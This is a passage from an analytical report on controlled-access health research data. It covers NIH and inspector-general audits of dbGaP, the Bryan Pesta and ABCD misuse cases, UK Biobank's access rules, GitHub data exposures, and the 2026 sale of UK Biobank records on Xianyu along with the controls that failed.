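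The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had raised similar concerns six years earlier. In *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health to Strengthen Controls* (2019), the auditors reported that NIH had not assessed the national security risks of giving genomic data to investigators abroad. It had approved access for two Chinese companies, WuXi Nextcode Genomics and Shenzhen BGI Technology, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation had identified as having ties to the Chinese government. It did not verify that foreign investigators had completed security training. As far as NIH officials knew, nobody had tested the user agreements in a foreign court.

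NIH agreed to update its policy as new threats emerge and to require training and security plans. It rejected a new security framework, a risk assessment and extra controls for foreign users, and it declined to check whether users had met the training requirement. Without those checks, the requirement is likely to be followed only by users who would have been careful anyway.

Closed systems need checking too. Researchers must analyse All of Us data on the programme's own cloud platform, and NIH officials told GAO that the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. But HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* recommended controls to stop users from downloading detailed participant data, which the programme's policies already prohibited, and from logging in from abroad without verified approval. NIH accepted all five of the auditors'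 recommendations, and the inspector general closed them as implemented in April 2026. HHS OIG's *NIH Generally Implemented System Controls Over the Sequence Read Archive* was more favourable, finding that the archive's controls were generally in place but needed some improvement.

### Bryan Pesta's three requests

In August 2019 Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio, and three co-authors published a paper that proposed genetics as a partial explanation for average differences in intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. The paper used data from a dbGaP study of about 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area. The university later dismissed Pesta, and he sued. In November 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled against him. In *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*, Judge Helene White (2025) described what had happened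 to the data.

Pesta testified that in March 2018 he and John Fuerst, one of the co-authors, discussed a project on race and IQ and how to get the data for it. Pesta then made three requests for the Philadelphia dataset:

- In April he proposed to look for differences in cognitive ability between the sexes.
- In July he proposed to test whether ancestry predicts mental health.
- In September he proposed to study polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to predict a trait. He wanted to know how well scores for educational attainment and schizophrenia carry over from one ethnic group to another.

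The third request did mention intelligence and separate analyses of White and African American participants, but Pesta had been much plainer with his own university. Eight days earlier he had asked for a paid sabbatical to research "why are some people (and groups of people) smarter than others", and the university had agreed.

Without NIH's permission, Pesta also uploaded some of the data to a server in the Netherlands that estimates a person's appearance from DNA. He called this an oversight and said NIH had let other researchers use the same program. On 29 August 2019 he renewed the July request without mentioning the paper on intelligence, which the journal accepted on 28 August and published on 30 August. He believed he had to report only papers that were already published.

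Other academics complained to the university about the paper. In September NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data and asked him for an explanation. Three months later, NIH and the university still renewed his third request, a fact he stressed in court. In May 2021, 20 months after its first email, NIH found that he had done research outside the July request, sent data to an unapproved service and failed to report the paper. The first finding concerned a companion paper on Hispanic Americans, which analysed polygenic scores and cognitive ability.

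NIH barred Pesta from its controlled data for three years, six times the longest suspension on the 2018 list. The university's provost called this the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a principal investigator. When he appealed, NIH upheld its findings and cited further violations, because Fuerst apparently had the data and refused to destroy them.

After its own investigation, the university dismissed Pesta in February 2022. He argued that his interests had changed, that his third request covered the new topic, and that his critics wanted to suppress research they considered racist. He had some evidence. One member of the investigating committee had wanted its report to condemn his research topic as unethical, and the committee apparently never passed his questions to witnesses. The court acknowledged "one or two procedural shortcomings". But the committee had left out most of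 the condemnation, and the court found no evidence from which a rational jury could conclude that the paper's content had motivated the dismissal. It also held that the university would have dismissed him for the violations anyway.

Each request stated an acceptable purpose, and the committee had no reason to read a sabbatical application. The university had both sets of documents, but its officials did not object to either. Outsiders raised concerns after reading the published paper. Pesta's employer imposed the heaviest penalty, which supports Dyke and colleagues' point that a university has disciplinary powers an archive lacks. NIH had no comparable power over Fuerst.

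### The ABCD children's data

The same weakness affected the larger Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which tracks brain development in American children. Its promotional material included a cartoon of a child reassured that scientists were protecting their information. In January 2026 The New York Times reported that fringe researchers had used data from ABCD and the Philadelphia study to argue that white people are intellectually superior.

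El Español's *Escándalo eugenésico en EEUU* (2026), which relayed the Times' findings, says the authors got the data through a researcher who had access and whom NIH was already investigating over another study of children's brains. ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* attributes the incident to misleading information in a request to NIH and says no names, addresses or birthdays leaked. El Español adds that in 2024 a person in China obtained ABCD data by pretending to be affiliated with an American university.

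The study's leaders had not told the families about the misuse because, according to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, they feared upsetting the children and drawing more attention to the reports. Participants therefore had no chance to decide whether to withdraw because of it. NIH has since moved the data to a new hub with a stricter application process.

The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* states that technical safeguards "cannot protect against analytic and interpretive misuse". This is partly right. A trusted research environment could have stopped Pesta from sending the data to the Dutch server and kept it off Fuerst's computer. But output checkers look for results that could identify a person, and a table of average scores for thousands of children would probably pass. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare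 the finished work with the approved purpose, and NIH does this mainly at renewal and close-out, using what the researcher reports.

### New rules since 2024

NIH updated its security requirements in July 2024, effective January 2025. Under the update, institutions attest that they meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for protecting sensitive government information on computers outside the government. The standard covers areas such as who can log in, how systems encrypt files and how staff respond to a breach.

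The update also set conditions for developers who build tools or platforms with controlled data. COGR (2024), an association of research universities, highlights in its summary the requirements to take NIH-specified security training and to report violations within 24 hours. The standard now also applies to users of ABCD data. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that some scientists are looking for ways around it.

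Stronger computer security should help with incidents such as the seven security breaches on GAO's list. It would not prevent the ten cases GAO lists in which researchers went beyond their approved request or the limits on the data, and it would not have stopped Pesta. NIH also has to take an attestation on trust unless it checks it.

**Countries of concern.** In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from the countries that the US government classes as countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Researchers in those countries had made about 7% of requests in fiscal 2023, or some 3,300, nearly all from China. The committees had approved them at about the same rate as other requests. NIH officials said that a few requests had raised doubts about the applicants' identities, and that reviewing so many was too much work. Existing users could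 still renew their access at first, but in April 2025 NIH prohibited access by institutions in those countries.

The case for the ban rests mainly on warnings from US intelligence agencies that foreign governments could use Americans' genomes for surveillance or coercion. NIH told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved a country of concern. The 2024 ABCD incident did involve one, according to the Times, but the person responsible gained access by claiming an American affiliation. A ban based on an institution's location therefore depends on checking that applicants work where they say they do.

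In September 2025, NIH set common standards for the repositories it supports in which federal employees decide who gets access (NIH 2025, NOT-OD-25-159). These repositories had to register immediately, adopt standard procedures for access requests from 1 November 2025, and meet standards for data submission, security and transparency from 25 February 2026. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that does. Some repositories without genomic data have adopted dbGaP's system for handling requests, so a procedure designed for genetic studies now governs access to other kinds of health data. NIH has separately restricted the sharing of generative AI models trained on controlled data.

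In December 2025 NIH published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy and proposed revisions to the Genomic Data Sharing Policy. It accepted comments until 18 March 2026 and released them in April in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). The policy was still a draft at that time.

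## UK Biobank's vetting rules and downloads, 2012 to 2025

NIH's committees have to match each request to the consent terms of a particular study. UK Biobank, a British charity, has a simpler task because its 500,000 volunteers all agreed to the same broad use of their data. They were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010. At an assessment centre, each answered questions about health and lifestyle, had physical measurements taken and gave biological samples. They also let UK Biobank follow them through their health records. The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* puts the database at more than 10,000 variables per volunteer, including a whole genome sequence. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to Rocher and Morley's BMJ editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*.

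### Who may use the data

UK Biobank developed its access procedures in 2010 and 2011, consulting the public and its participants, according to medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*. It opened to researchers in 2012. The fullest account of the rules is in UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). The board set up this committee after data appeared for sale in China. Its members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, so its favourable judgements need some caution. Its download figures, however, reflect poorly on the charity.

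UK Biobank requires applicants to be bona fide researchers whose work is health-related and in the public interest. It applies the same test to universities, charities, governments and companies in any country, because participants consented to their data being used on equal terms.

An institution must show a track record of legitimate health research. It must also operate from a country that complies with international regulations and is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Individual researchers must belong to a recognised research organisation, and staff check their backgrounds. In its registration guide, UK Biobank asks for up to five peer-reviewed publications. Software then checks every institution and researcher against sanctions lists.

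These checks concern the applicant's legitimacy, and UK Biobank did not treat China as a special risk the way NIH later did. In 2019 senior figures from two of its funders attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the resource. By 2025 one in five successful applications came from China, which worried intelligence officials, according to Rocher and Morley. UK Biobank says it discussed certain categories of applicant with government security advisers.

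For each project, the applicant summarises the research, confirms that it meets the test, chooses a tier of data and describes any new variables the work will create. Staff scientists review the application. According to *UK Biobank*, a Yale guide for applicants, they pass unusual or contentious cases to a committee of the board, which may approve or decline them. The Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford, also reviews applications. The board's committee sometimes consults an ethics committee or a panel of participants. Researchers don't need separate ethics approval, because UK Biobank's own approval covers them.

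### The agreement and the annual report

The institution then signs a Material Transfer Agreement, UK Biobank's version of a data use agreement. The *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012) already described the terms as non-negotiable and required successful applicants to reapply if they did not sign within 90 days. Each collaborating institution signs its own copy. The agreement limits the institution to the approved research and forbids it to sell the data or pass it to anyone else. It normally lasts three years, after which the institution must delete its copy of the data.

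Every year the institution must report on the project, confirm that everyone with access has registered, name any outside data processors and attest that it is complying with the agreement. Under its 2022 guidance, if a report was overdue, UK Biobank would send reminders, then move the project to "lapsed" status. UK Biobank also checks that publications match the approved project and that their authors are registered researchers, and asks for an explanation of any mismatch.

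Institutions make their declarations only once a year, although the Oversight Committee calls them "a real-time mechanism" for oversight. A researcher who shares a file with a colleague in February may not have to declare anything until December, and can then leave it out. Comparing authors and publications is a better check because it uses evidence that the researcher has to make public, but it cannot reveal misuse that never leads to a paper.

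### From set questions to exploration

At first, UK Biobank approved projects that tested a stated hypothesis, and it supplied only the data needed to test it. A team studying whether coffee drinking affects the risk of kidney stones, for instance, would have needed records of diet, kidney diagnoses and a few factors that might distort the comparison, such as age and weight. If the team had also requested psychiatric diagnoses, a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to question the request.

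This approach worked poorly for genetics. Genome-wide association studies do not start with a suspect gene, and researchers may repeat the same search for hundreds of diseases. When genotype data became available in 2016 and 2017, the access committee agreed to accept "hypothesis-generating" projects, which received broader datasets for exploratory analysis. Applications from abroad rose substantially, particularly from the United States.

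The Oversight Committee does not discuss how the change affected project review, but the change must have weakened review in several ways. Reviewers could no longer treat a mismatch between the question and the requested variables as a warning sign, since almost any variable might be relevant to an exploratory project. Comparing publications with the approved scope also became less informative, because a broad scope covers more papers. Each download contained more about each participant, so a careless researcher could expose more. This does not make the decision wrong, since exploratory studies are a large part of what the resource is for. But UK Biobank kept distributing data by download after giving up one of its main checks on who received which data.

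### UK Biobank and the Five Safes

UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, and the Oversight Committee sets out how its practice met each heading.

| Heading | UK Biobank's account of its practice |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | It approves only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | It vets all researchers |
| Safe settings | Researchers accept strict security requirements in the agreement |
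| Safe data | It de-identifies the data before release |
| Safe outputs | It reviews researchers' publications |

The last two controls on this list are the ones a custodian can apply to the data itself, but UK Biobank applied only one of them, de-identification, before releasing a file. For safe outputs, it read papers that researchers had already written. This might reveal a project outside its approved scope, but it could not stop a file from leaving a university's server. For safe settings, UK Biobank relied on a promise about computers it did not run.

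In practice, UK Biobank released its data as licensed files, one of the release methods compared earlier. Such files usually contain less detail to make up for weak control over where they are used. But UK Biobank's files included month and year of birth, dated hospital diagnoses and, on request, location to the nearest square kilometre. That is closer to the detail a custodian would allow inside a trusted research environment.

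UK Biobank defends its use of downloads by saying that suitable software did not exist in 2012 and that downloads were then the normal way to supply research data. Downloads were normal, as dbGaP's practice shows. Suitable software did not exist for genomic data on this scale, although ONS had already built a closed laboratory for its own confidential records.

### Twelve years of downloads

Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let more than 4,000 projects download participant-level data. It allowed about 1,500 institutions to hold copies. About 3,000 projects still had data when UK Biobank changed its policy in 2024, and it let them keep it until their agreements ran out. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects still held downloaded data, and the last of them should finish by April 2027.

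The Oversight Committee also found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion although their agreements had expired. medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* compares this figure with the 1,500 and concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm that they have deleted the data. The fraction is uncertain because the committee lists the two groups separately and does not say how much they overlap. If all 700 are among the 1,500, the fraction is 47%. The rate among institutions whose deadline has passed would then be higher, because some of the 1,500 are not yet due to delete anything.

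Some institutions may have deleted their files without confirming it, perhaps because the principal investigator had moved or the reminder went to an old address, while others may have confirmed deletion but forgotten a copy on a former student's laptop. UK Biobank's agreement gives it the right to audit institutions, and the committee recommended that it now do so, starting with the riskiest cases. In August 2026, 14 years after the first downloads, UK Biobank announced plans to hire two independent organisations to report on the state of deletion.

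### Participant data on public code sites

Scientific journals often require authors to publish the code behind an analysis so that others can check it. Most authors put it on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A researcher who keeps the code and the data in the same folder can accidentally publish both. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of every file, so deleting the data later does not remove it from the project's history.

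UK Biobank's chief executive, Sir Rory Collins, writes in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that in 2022 UK Biobank first found that a researcher had exposed participant data. He says the researcher removed the data immediately and UK Biobank reminded all approved users of their obligations. More cases followed as journals pressed more authors to publish their code. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking it to remove material, according to The Next Web's report on a Guardian investigation published in March 2026. One of the exposed files held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants.

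Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, who co-wrote the BMJ editorial, counted 110 notices covering 197 code repositories by 170 developers around the world. He published the count in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, which he posted under the name Cynddl in April 2026. The total number of exposures is probably higher, because some researchers remove data when UK Biobank asks them to, and those cases need no notice. medConfidential writes that UK Biobank has admitted more than 500 breaches. However, the notices don't show how much each file contained, so a fragment of one table counts the same as the diagnoses of 400,000 people.

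UK Biobank responded with mandatory training and a tool that researchers must use to check their code before they publish it. It also searches code-sharing sites every day. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes a fast scan of each file's full history for patterns such as participant ID numbers, followed by an AI system that reads the project as a human reviewer would. Staff then check the results and ask the researcher or the website to remove any real data.

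The training and the checking tool can prevent a careless upload, but the daily searches find data only after they have become public, when anyone may already have copied them. The Oversight Committee accepted this and concluded that the real remedy is to reduce the number of downloaded datasets, since a researcher without a local copy cannot upload one by mistake. In March, three months before the committee apologised, Collins had taken a calmer view, telling participants that their personal information was safe and that "we do not believe there is a cause for any concern".

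### Can someone identify a participant?

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers. It also withholds free-text notes, rare occupations and the names of hospitals, and blurs the faces in brain scans. For participants in thinly populated areas, it gives a less precise location, accurate only to ten kilometres. UK Biobank does not share its master ID numbers. It gives each project a different set, so its staff can trace a leaked file to the project that received it.

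The dates are the main weakness. A volunteer gave a Guardian reporter her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her hospital record in an exposed file. Collins replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality because the volunteer had chosen to supply the information. But people often tell friends and colleagues about their operations, and many post about them online.

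Two facts can be enough to identify a volunteer, as a rough calculation shows. The volunteers' birth dates span about 400 months, so about 1,200 of them were born in each month. If one in 50 has had a certain operation in the past 20 years, or 240 months, the expected number of other volunteers who share both a person's birth month and the month of their operation is 1,200 × 1/50 × 1/240, or 0.1. Someone who knows that a colleague joined UK Biobank, and knows these two dates, would find only one matching record about nine times in ten.

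The search is much less reliable if they don't know whether the colleague joined. Only about one in 50 Britons of that generation did, so about five other people in the country would fit the description, and a single matching record would have only about a one-in-six chance of being the colleague's. Knowing about a second operation or a rare diagnosis would make the match far more certain.

DNA is riskier in principle because a few dozen positions can distinguish one person from everyone else. UK Biobank considers the practical risk small, since an intruder would need a named DNA profile of the same person from another source. It still advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases.

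UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help. The Oversight Committee expresses this as a rate of fewer than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years, but that figure is based only on known cases and is not an estimate of the risk. Someone who looked up a former partner, for example, would have no reason to report it. The committee concedes that the field lacks hard evidence and has proposed outside research. When UK Biobank data appeared for sale in April 2026, the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that he could not completely guarantee that nobody could be identified (AP, *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale*, 2026).

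Rocher and Morley note that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in them using public sources and standard investigative techniques. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher adds that participants and the NHS received assurances from 2006 to 2021 that UK Biobank would share only anonymised data. Judging by the Guardian's test, that promise was too strong for files this detailed.

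### Insurers and race science

Two other disputes were more about what counts as proper use of the data than about security. In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector companies access to data for several projects, although it had said in its early days that insurers would not get it. UK Biobank defended the projects as health-related research by approved users, which participants' consent allowed.

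Nobody broke the rules, so tighter security would not have resolved the issue. A model that predicts who will develop a chronic disease is plainly health-related. Whether it serves the public interest depends on what the insurer does with it, and the access test has no separate category for commercial uses that participants might dislike. The consent form supports UK Biobank's position, but a volunteer who remembered the earlier assurance had a fair complaint. Rocher and Morley cite academic criticism that the consent documents and leaflets kept participants uninformed.

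Of half a million participants, the Oversight Committee counted 31 confirmed withdrawals after the reports about insurers and 166 after later reports about researchers in China. Withdrawals are a poor measure of approval, because a participant who objects to one use may not want to leave a study that helps research on dementia or cancer.

In 2024, members of a group that promotes racist pseudoscience were filmed claiming that they had obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said that it had found no evidence for this. The filmed claim is weak evidence of a leak, and the group may have had only summary results that anyone can download. But UK Biobank could not disprove the claim, because some 1,500 institutions had copies of its data on their computers and it could not see who opened them. The Oversight Committee acknowledges cases in which researchers used the data for purposes that would not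 qualify as health-related, though it names none.

### The platform and its gap

UK Biobank began to build a closed system because the genome sequences of 500,000 people would fill petabytes, which few universities could store. In 2019 Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, committed £20 million for a cloud platform. The Research Analysis Platform opened to all researchers in September 2021. Researchers could analyse the whole genomes only there, but UK Biobank kept offering everything else for download for almost three more years.

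In May 2024 UK Biobank decided to make its online Research Analysis Platform the default way to use its data, and it told researchers in July. New projects could use the data only on the platform, and by the end of August engineers had marked the source files in thousands of existing workspaces as non-downloadable. Tens of thousands of users had to take training. About 200 institutions received exemptions, typically until the end of 2026, after medical imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that some models in her field take months to run and that this work would stop without an exemption.

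The block covered only the files that UK Biobank had supplied. Scientists have to take away their own results, such as a graph or a table of averages for a journal article, so the platform let them download any file they had made, and nobody checked the contents. A user could remove a column from the table of participants or rename its headings, then save it as a new file, and the system would treat it as a result. The rules forbade this, and the company that ran the platform alerted UK Biobank to unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. The platform was therefore not yet a true trusted research environment.

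Output checking was the missing part. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff at its scale of use, and chose to develop an automated airlock instead. It worked on the specification from March 2025 to February 2026 and planned to have the whole system running in the second quarter of 2027.

UK Biobank knew about the gap while it waited. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records, which it was due to receive, would not go to researchers on the platform until output checking was in place. The same people's hospital diagnoses, questionnaires and blood measurements stayed available without output checking. UK Biobank believes the data offered for sale in April 2026 left the platform through this gap, in files that users had altered and then exported.

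## The 2026 sale listings and the closure of UK Biobank's platform

On 14 April 2026 a researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that somebody was selling its participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace where individuals sell to one another. The researcher asked to remain anonymous, and UK Biobank presumes the email came from China. Nine days later UK Biobank closed its analysis platform to all researchers. The fullest account is the June report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee.

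### Three listings among 160

UK Biobank's staff spent four days going through more than 160 Xianyu listings by about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data.

Sellers advertise on Xianyu but deliver the files by other means, and some named Quark Cloud Drive, an online storage service, in their listings. Staff therefore had to get samples before they could tell what was on offer. Participant ID numbers differ from project to project, so the numbers in a sample showed where it had come from.

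The listing in the original email advertised records for all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as buyers, received screenshots from the seller and matched them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher replied that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a registered colleague's credentials, exported the data and put them up for sale.

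Another listing had too little detail to identify the data. A contractor that monitors the internet for UK Biobank obtained an extract, which staff traced to a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there gave a similar explanation, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing offered code for extracting protein measurements and showed a table of ID numbers from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher at Chao-Yang approached the seller, examined the dataset and told UK Biobank that it came from somewhere else. UK Biobank analysed a copy and found that it had supplied the data to a project at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The seller had therefore advertised with one project's ID numbers while holding another project's data, and nobody has explained how this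 happened.

On 25 April a second anonymous informant, also presumed to be in China, accused a medical analytics and training company called MUMDATA of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the informant's sample to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University and told the university to have the data removed.

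### What nobody has verified

The committee warns that its account relies heavily on what the institutions and their lead researchers told it, which it had little chance to check. A hospital that blames an unregistered individual looks careless rather than complicit, so its explanation needs checking. The committee also doesn't know what motivated the sellers or who stood to benefit.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Collins told participants that "we were advised that no sales had been made", and Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported Ian Murray's statement that the vendor did not believe there had been any purchases. This is weak evidence, because delivery happens outside Xianyu and a private deal could have been made without a sale on the site. At least two outsiders, UK Biobank's contractor and the lead researcher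 at Chao-Yang, obtained data from the listings, although both were investigating.

The privacy campaigners at medConfidential go much further. Their *reply to smc exchange* (2026) claims that the NHS records, questionnaires, and genome and protein summaries have "all leaked". The evidence published so far doesn't establish that, because the Xiangya seller's screenshots and the Tongji extract each showed only a subset of the data. But UK Biobank can't disprove the claim either.

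UK Biobank's belief that all three sets of data left through the platform is also partly conjecture. The Xiangya project had been running for years and had also downloaded files to its own computers, and the committee doesn't explain how UK Biobank ruled out those files as the source. UK Biobank is reviewing the platform's logs back to mid-2024, which may settle the question, though the committee cautions that the logs may be incomplete. Separately, criminal investigators at the Information Commissioner's Office have asked UK Biobank for information to find out whether a third party broke section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section makes it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them.

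### Which controls failed

On UK Biobank's account, the sellers got past a control at every step.

| Step | Control | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Only vetted and trained researchers could register | In the Xiangya and Tongji cases, an unregistered person used a colleague's account |
| Copying | The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied | Users altered the tables, and the platform treated them as results |
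| Exporting | The company running the platform reported unusual downloads | Reports came after the download, and nobody checked files before they left |
| Selling | The institution's contract forbade it | The contract could not physically stop anyone who held a file |
| Detection | UK Biobank and a contractor searched the internet | Neither found the listings |

UK Biobank had vetted the account holders, but that vetting didn't cover anyone who borrowed an account. According to *2FA for UKB-RAP*, a help page from DNAnexus, the company that runs the platform, every user has needed a one-time code as well as a password since June 2025. This stops a thief who has only the password, but not a student whose colleague shares the code. The committee gives no dates for the exports, but if they took place after June 2025, the registered colleagues probably helped, or at least left their phones within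 reach.

Output checking would have been the most useful control, because it would have applied whoever was logged in. Its absence was publicly known before the listings came to light. In March 2026, a month earlier, medConfidential observed that the platform seemed to lack output checking. UK Biobank had itself announced that it would seek a supplier for an output checking service in early 2026.

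The independent risk expert the committee appointed concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the email. Its searches were designed to find exposed data, such as a table left on GitHub. A Xianyu listing contains a description, usually in Chinese, and perhaps a picture, so a program looking for participant ID numbers would probably find nothing. The committee recommended a dedicated security team inside UK Biobank to look for misuse.

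UK Biobank began investigating quickly but was slow to tell others. Staff opened an incident within an hour of the email, and a response team met within the next hour. The chief executive learned of it the following afternoon, and the full board a week after the email. The committee now wants the board to be told about such incidents within 24 hours.

### Closing the platform

UK Biobank asked the government for help on 20 April, and Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings and began automatically searching for new ones. The government also asked UK Biobank to suspend the platform. Engineers began shutting it down at 10:45 on 23 April, shortly before Murray addressed the House of Commons, and terminated every running analysis. At 12:15 UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them that access had stopped and should return in early May.

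UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji hospitals. It is closing all projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji, including those of researchers uninvolved in the listings. These penalties are much harsher than the one- to six-month suspensions that NIH imposed on individual users in its earlier cases. UK Biobank may reconsider the bans on Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when its investigation ends. It has also written to the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, whose project had received the data that the Chao-Yang researcher examined, but the committee reports no ban there.

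Some politicians thought the response too mild. In a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP asked of the ban, "is that it?", and also asked whether the Chinese state might now have the full dataset. UK Biobank's harshest penalty is to withdraw access, which matters little to a seller who already has a copy. The committee recommended a review of "more extensive sanctions on researchers".

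UK Biobank had agreed with ministers not to announce anything before Murray's statement, so many volunteers learned of the sale from the news. UK Biobank then emailed about 313,000 people between 28 April and 1 May and posted about 112,000 letters, the last of them on 7 May, more than three weeks after the anonymous email. It staggered the emails to keep internet providers from treating them as spam and to let its contact centre cope with the replies. The committee calls the timing "the single most powerful driver of participant dissatisfaction" and recommends making arrangements to contact everyone on the same day.

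By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, 9 had changed their minds after talking to staff, and 109 were still undecided or waiting. About one in 2,700 of the people UK Biobank contacted had confirmed their withdrawal, slightly fewer than after earlier newspaper reports about researchers in China. The committee calls the rate low, but the count stops about two weeks after the last letters went out. Withdrawing also cannot remove someone's record from a file that a seller already holds.

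By 7 May researchers had sent UK Biobank 97 queries about the incident. Some had missed thesis deadlines or expected to, and others were worried about conference submissions, annual reports and funders' milestones. They complained of losing analyses midway and of having no date for the platform's return. Senior staff heard similar concerns privately from academia and industry. UK Biobank describes the tone as negative but respectful, and most correspondents seemed to accept the need for the closure. This early count is a poor measure of the eventual harm, because during the two weeks it covers researchers still expected the platform to return in May.

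The harm also spread beyond existing projects, as UK Biobank stopped taking new applications. Researchers whose applications were under review on 23 April must apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026; UKB-RAP is the Research Analysis Platform). UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) put the next data release in the first half of 2027.

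In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, Collins promised that researchers would not pay for storage during the closure or for jobs UK Biobank had terminated. The suspension did not cover files that researchers had already downloaded, so the closure most affected those who had worked only on the platform, as UK Biobank had asked.

### Checking every file that leaves

The initial plan was a much smaller change. On 23 April Collins told participants that UK Biobank would strictly limit the size of files researchers could export and monitor exports daily.

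A limit on file size would have been a poor barrier. Suppose a thief wants an ID number, a month and year of birth, and one diagnosis code for each of 500,000 participants. At about 20 characters a row, the file would be 10 megabytes. A legitimate table of results from a genome-wide association study may have ten million rows, one for each variant, which at 50 characters a row comes to 500 megabytes. Any limit that allowed the results table would also allow the thief's file. The committee's report instead recommends keeping the platform closed until UK Biobank can check what leaves it.

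UK Biobank says manual checks would require more than 80 staff because researchers use its data on an unprecedented scale. It has not published the calculation, but the figure is plausible. If each checker works 220 days a year and seven hours a day, 80 people supply about 123,000 hours, or a little over four hours for each of the 28,582 researchers. If checking a file takes half an hour, each researcher could export eight or nine files a year, and a scientist revising a paper might want that many in a month.

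The estimate helps explain why UK Biobank chose to wait for an automated system, and why waiting was risky. At an assumed £50,000 per person, 80 checkers would cost £4 million a year, which is a lot for a charity, though Wellcome had committed five times as much to build the platform. A smaller team could have checked a sample of files, or only those with one row per participant. This would have been less thorough but would still have given a seller some reason to worry.

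UK Biobank put the two parts of the automated system out to tender in February 2026. The first, due in October or November, is the airlock, where files wait for a decision. The second, scheduled for April to June 2027, is an AI-based "decision engine" that examines the files so that staff have fewer to read. NHS England could then assess the platform by the end of 2027 for accreditation as a secure data environment, the government's term for a trusted research environment.

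The promised date for the automated checks has slipped. In April Collins told participants to expect them around the end of 2026, but the committee's June summary gave early 2027 and its annex gave the second quarter.

### Tighter limits or wide sharing

Critics and defenders of UK Biobank agreed that it needed better technical controls. They differed over whether controls of that kind are enough.

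The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* describes the incident as an example of the well-known risks of sharing de-identified data. It argues that little effective oversight remains once data leave a controlled environment. This is a strong argument against downloads. It also bears on the platform, which had no output checks and so was a controlled environment only for users who followed its rules.

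Nature's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) argues that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough, and that even closed environments cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users. It calls for an international accord that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions. Such an accord could help punish the sellers, over whom a British charity has little power. But states would have to negotiate it, and real-time auditing would have to recognise a disguised participant table as it left the platform, which is already the job of an output check.

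UK Biobank has long held that scientific value and compliance, not geopolitics, should decide who gets data. Collins defended this position in the same message in which he apologised, writing that sharing data responsibly with scientists around the world allows discoveries "that would not otherwise be possible". The government called the sale an unacceptable abuse, but told the House of Lords that it expected UK Biobank to remain a leading health research resource, according to Parallel Parliament. A 2026 Nature article, *Open data is key to genomics research*, adds in its title the condition that the information can be kept safe.

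The obvious way to tighten access further is to ban Chinese institutions, as NIH has. If UK Biobank had done so, the four banned hospitals would have had no accounts for anyone to borrow, which might have prevented these sales. But a ban would have excluded the source of about one in five successful applications, and it could not have recalled files that Chinese institutions had already downloaded. Account-sharing and disguised exports are also possible in any country. Both people who alerted UK Biobank are presumed to be in China, and a charity that relies on tip-offs has reason to keep honest researchers on its side.

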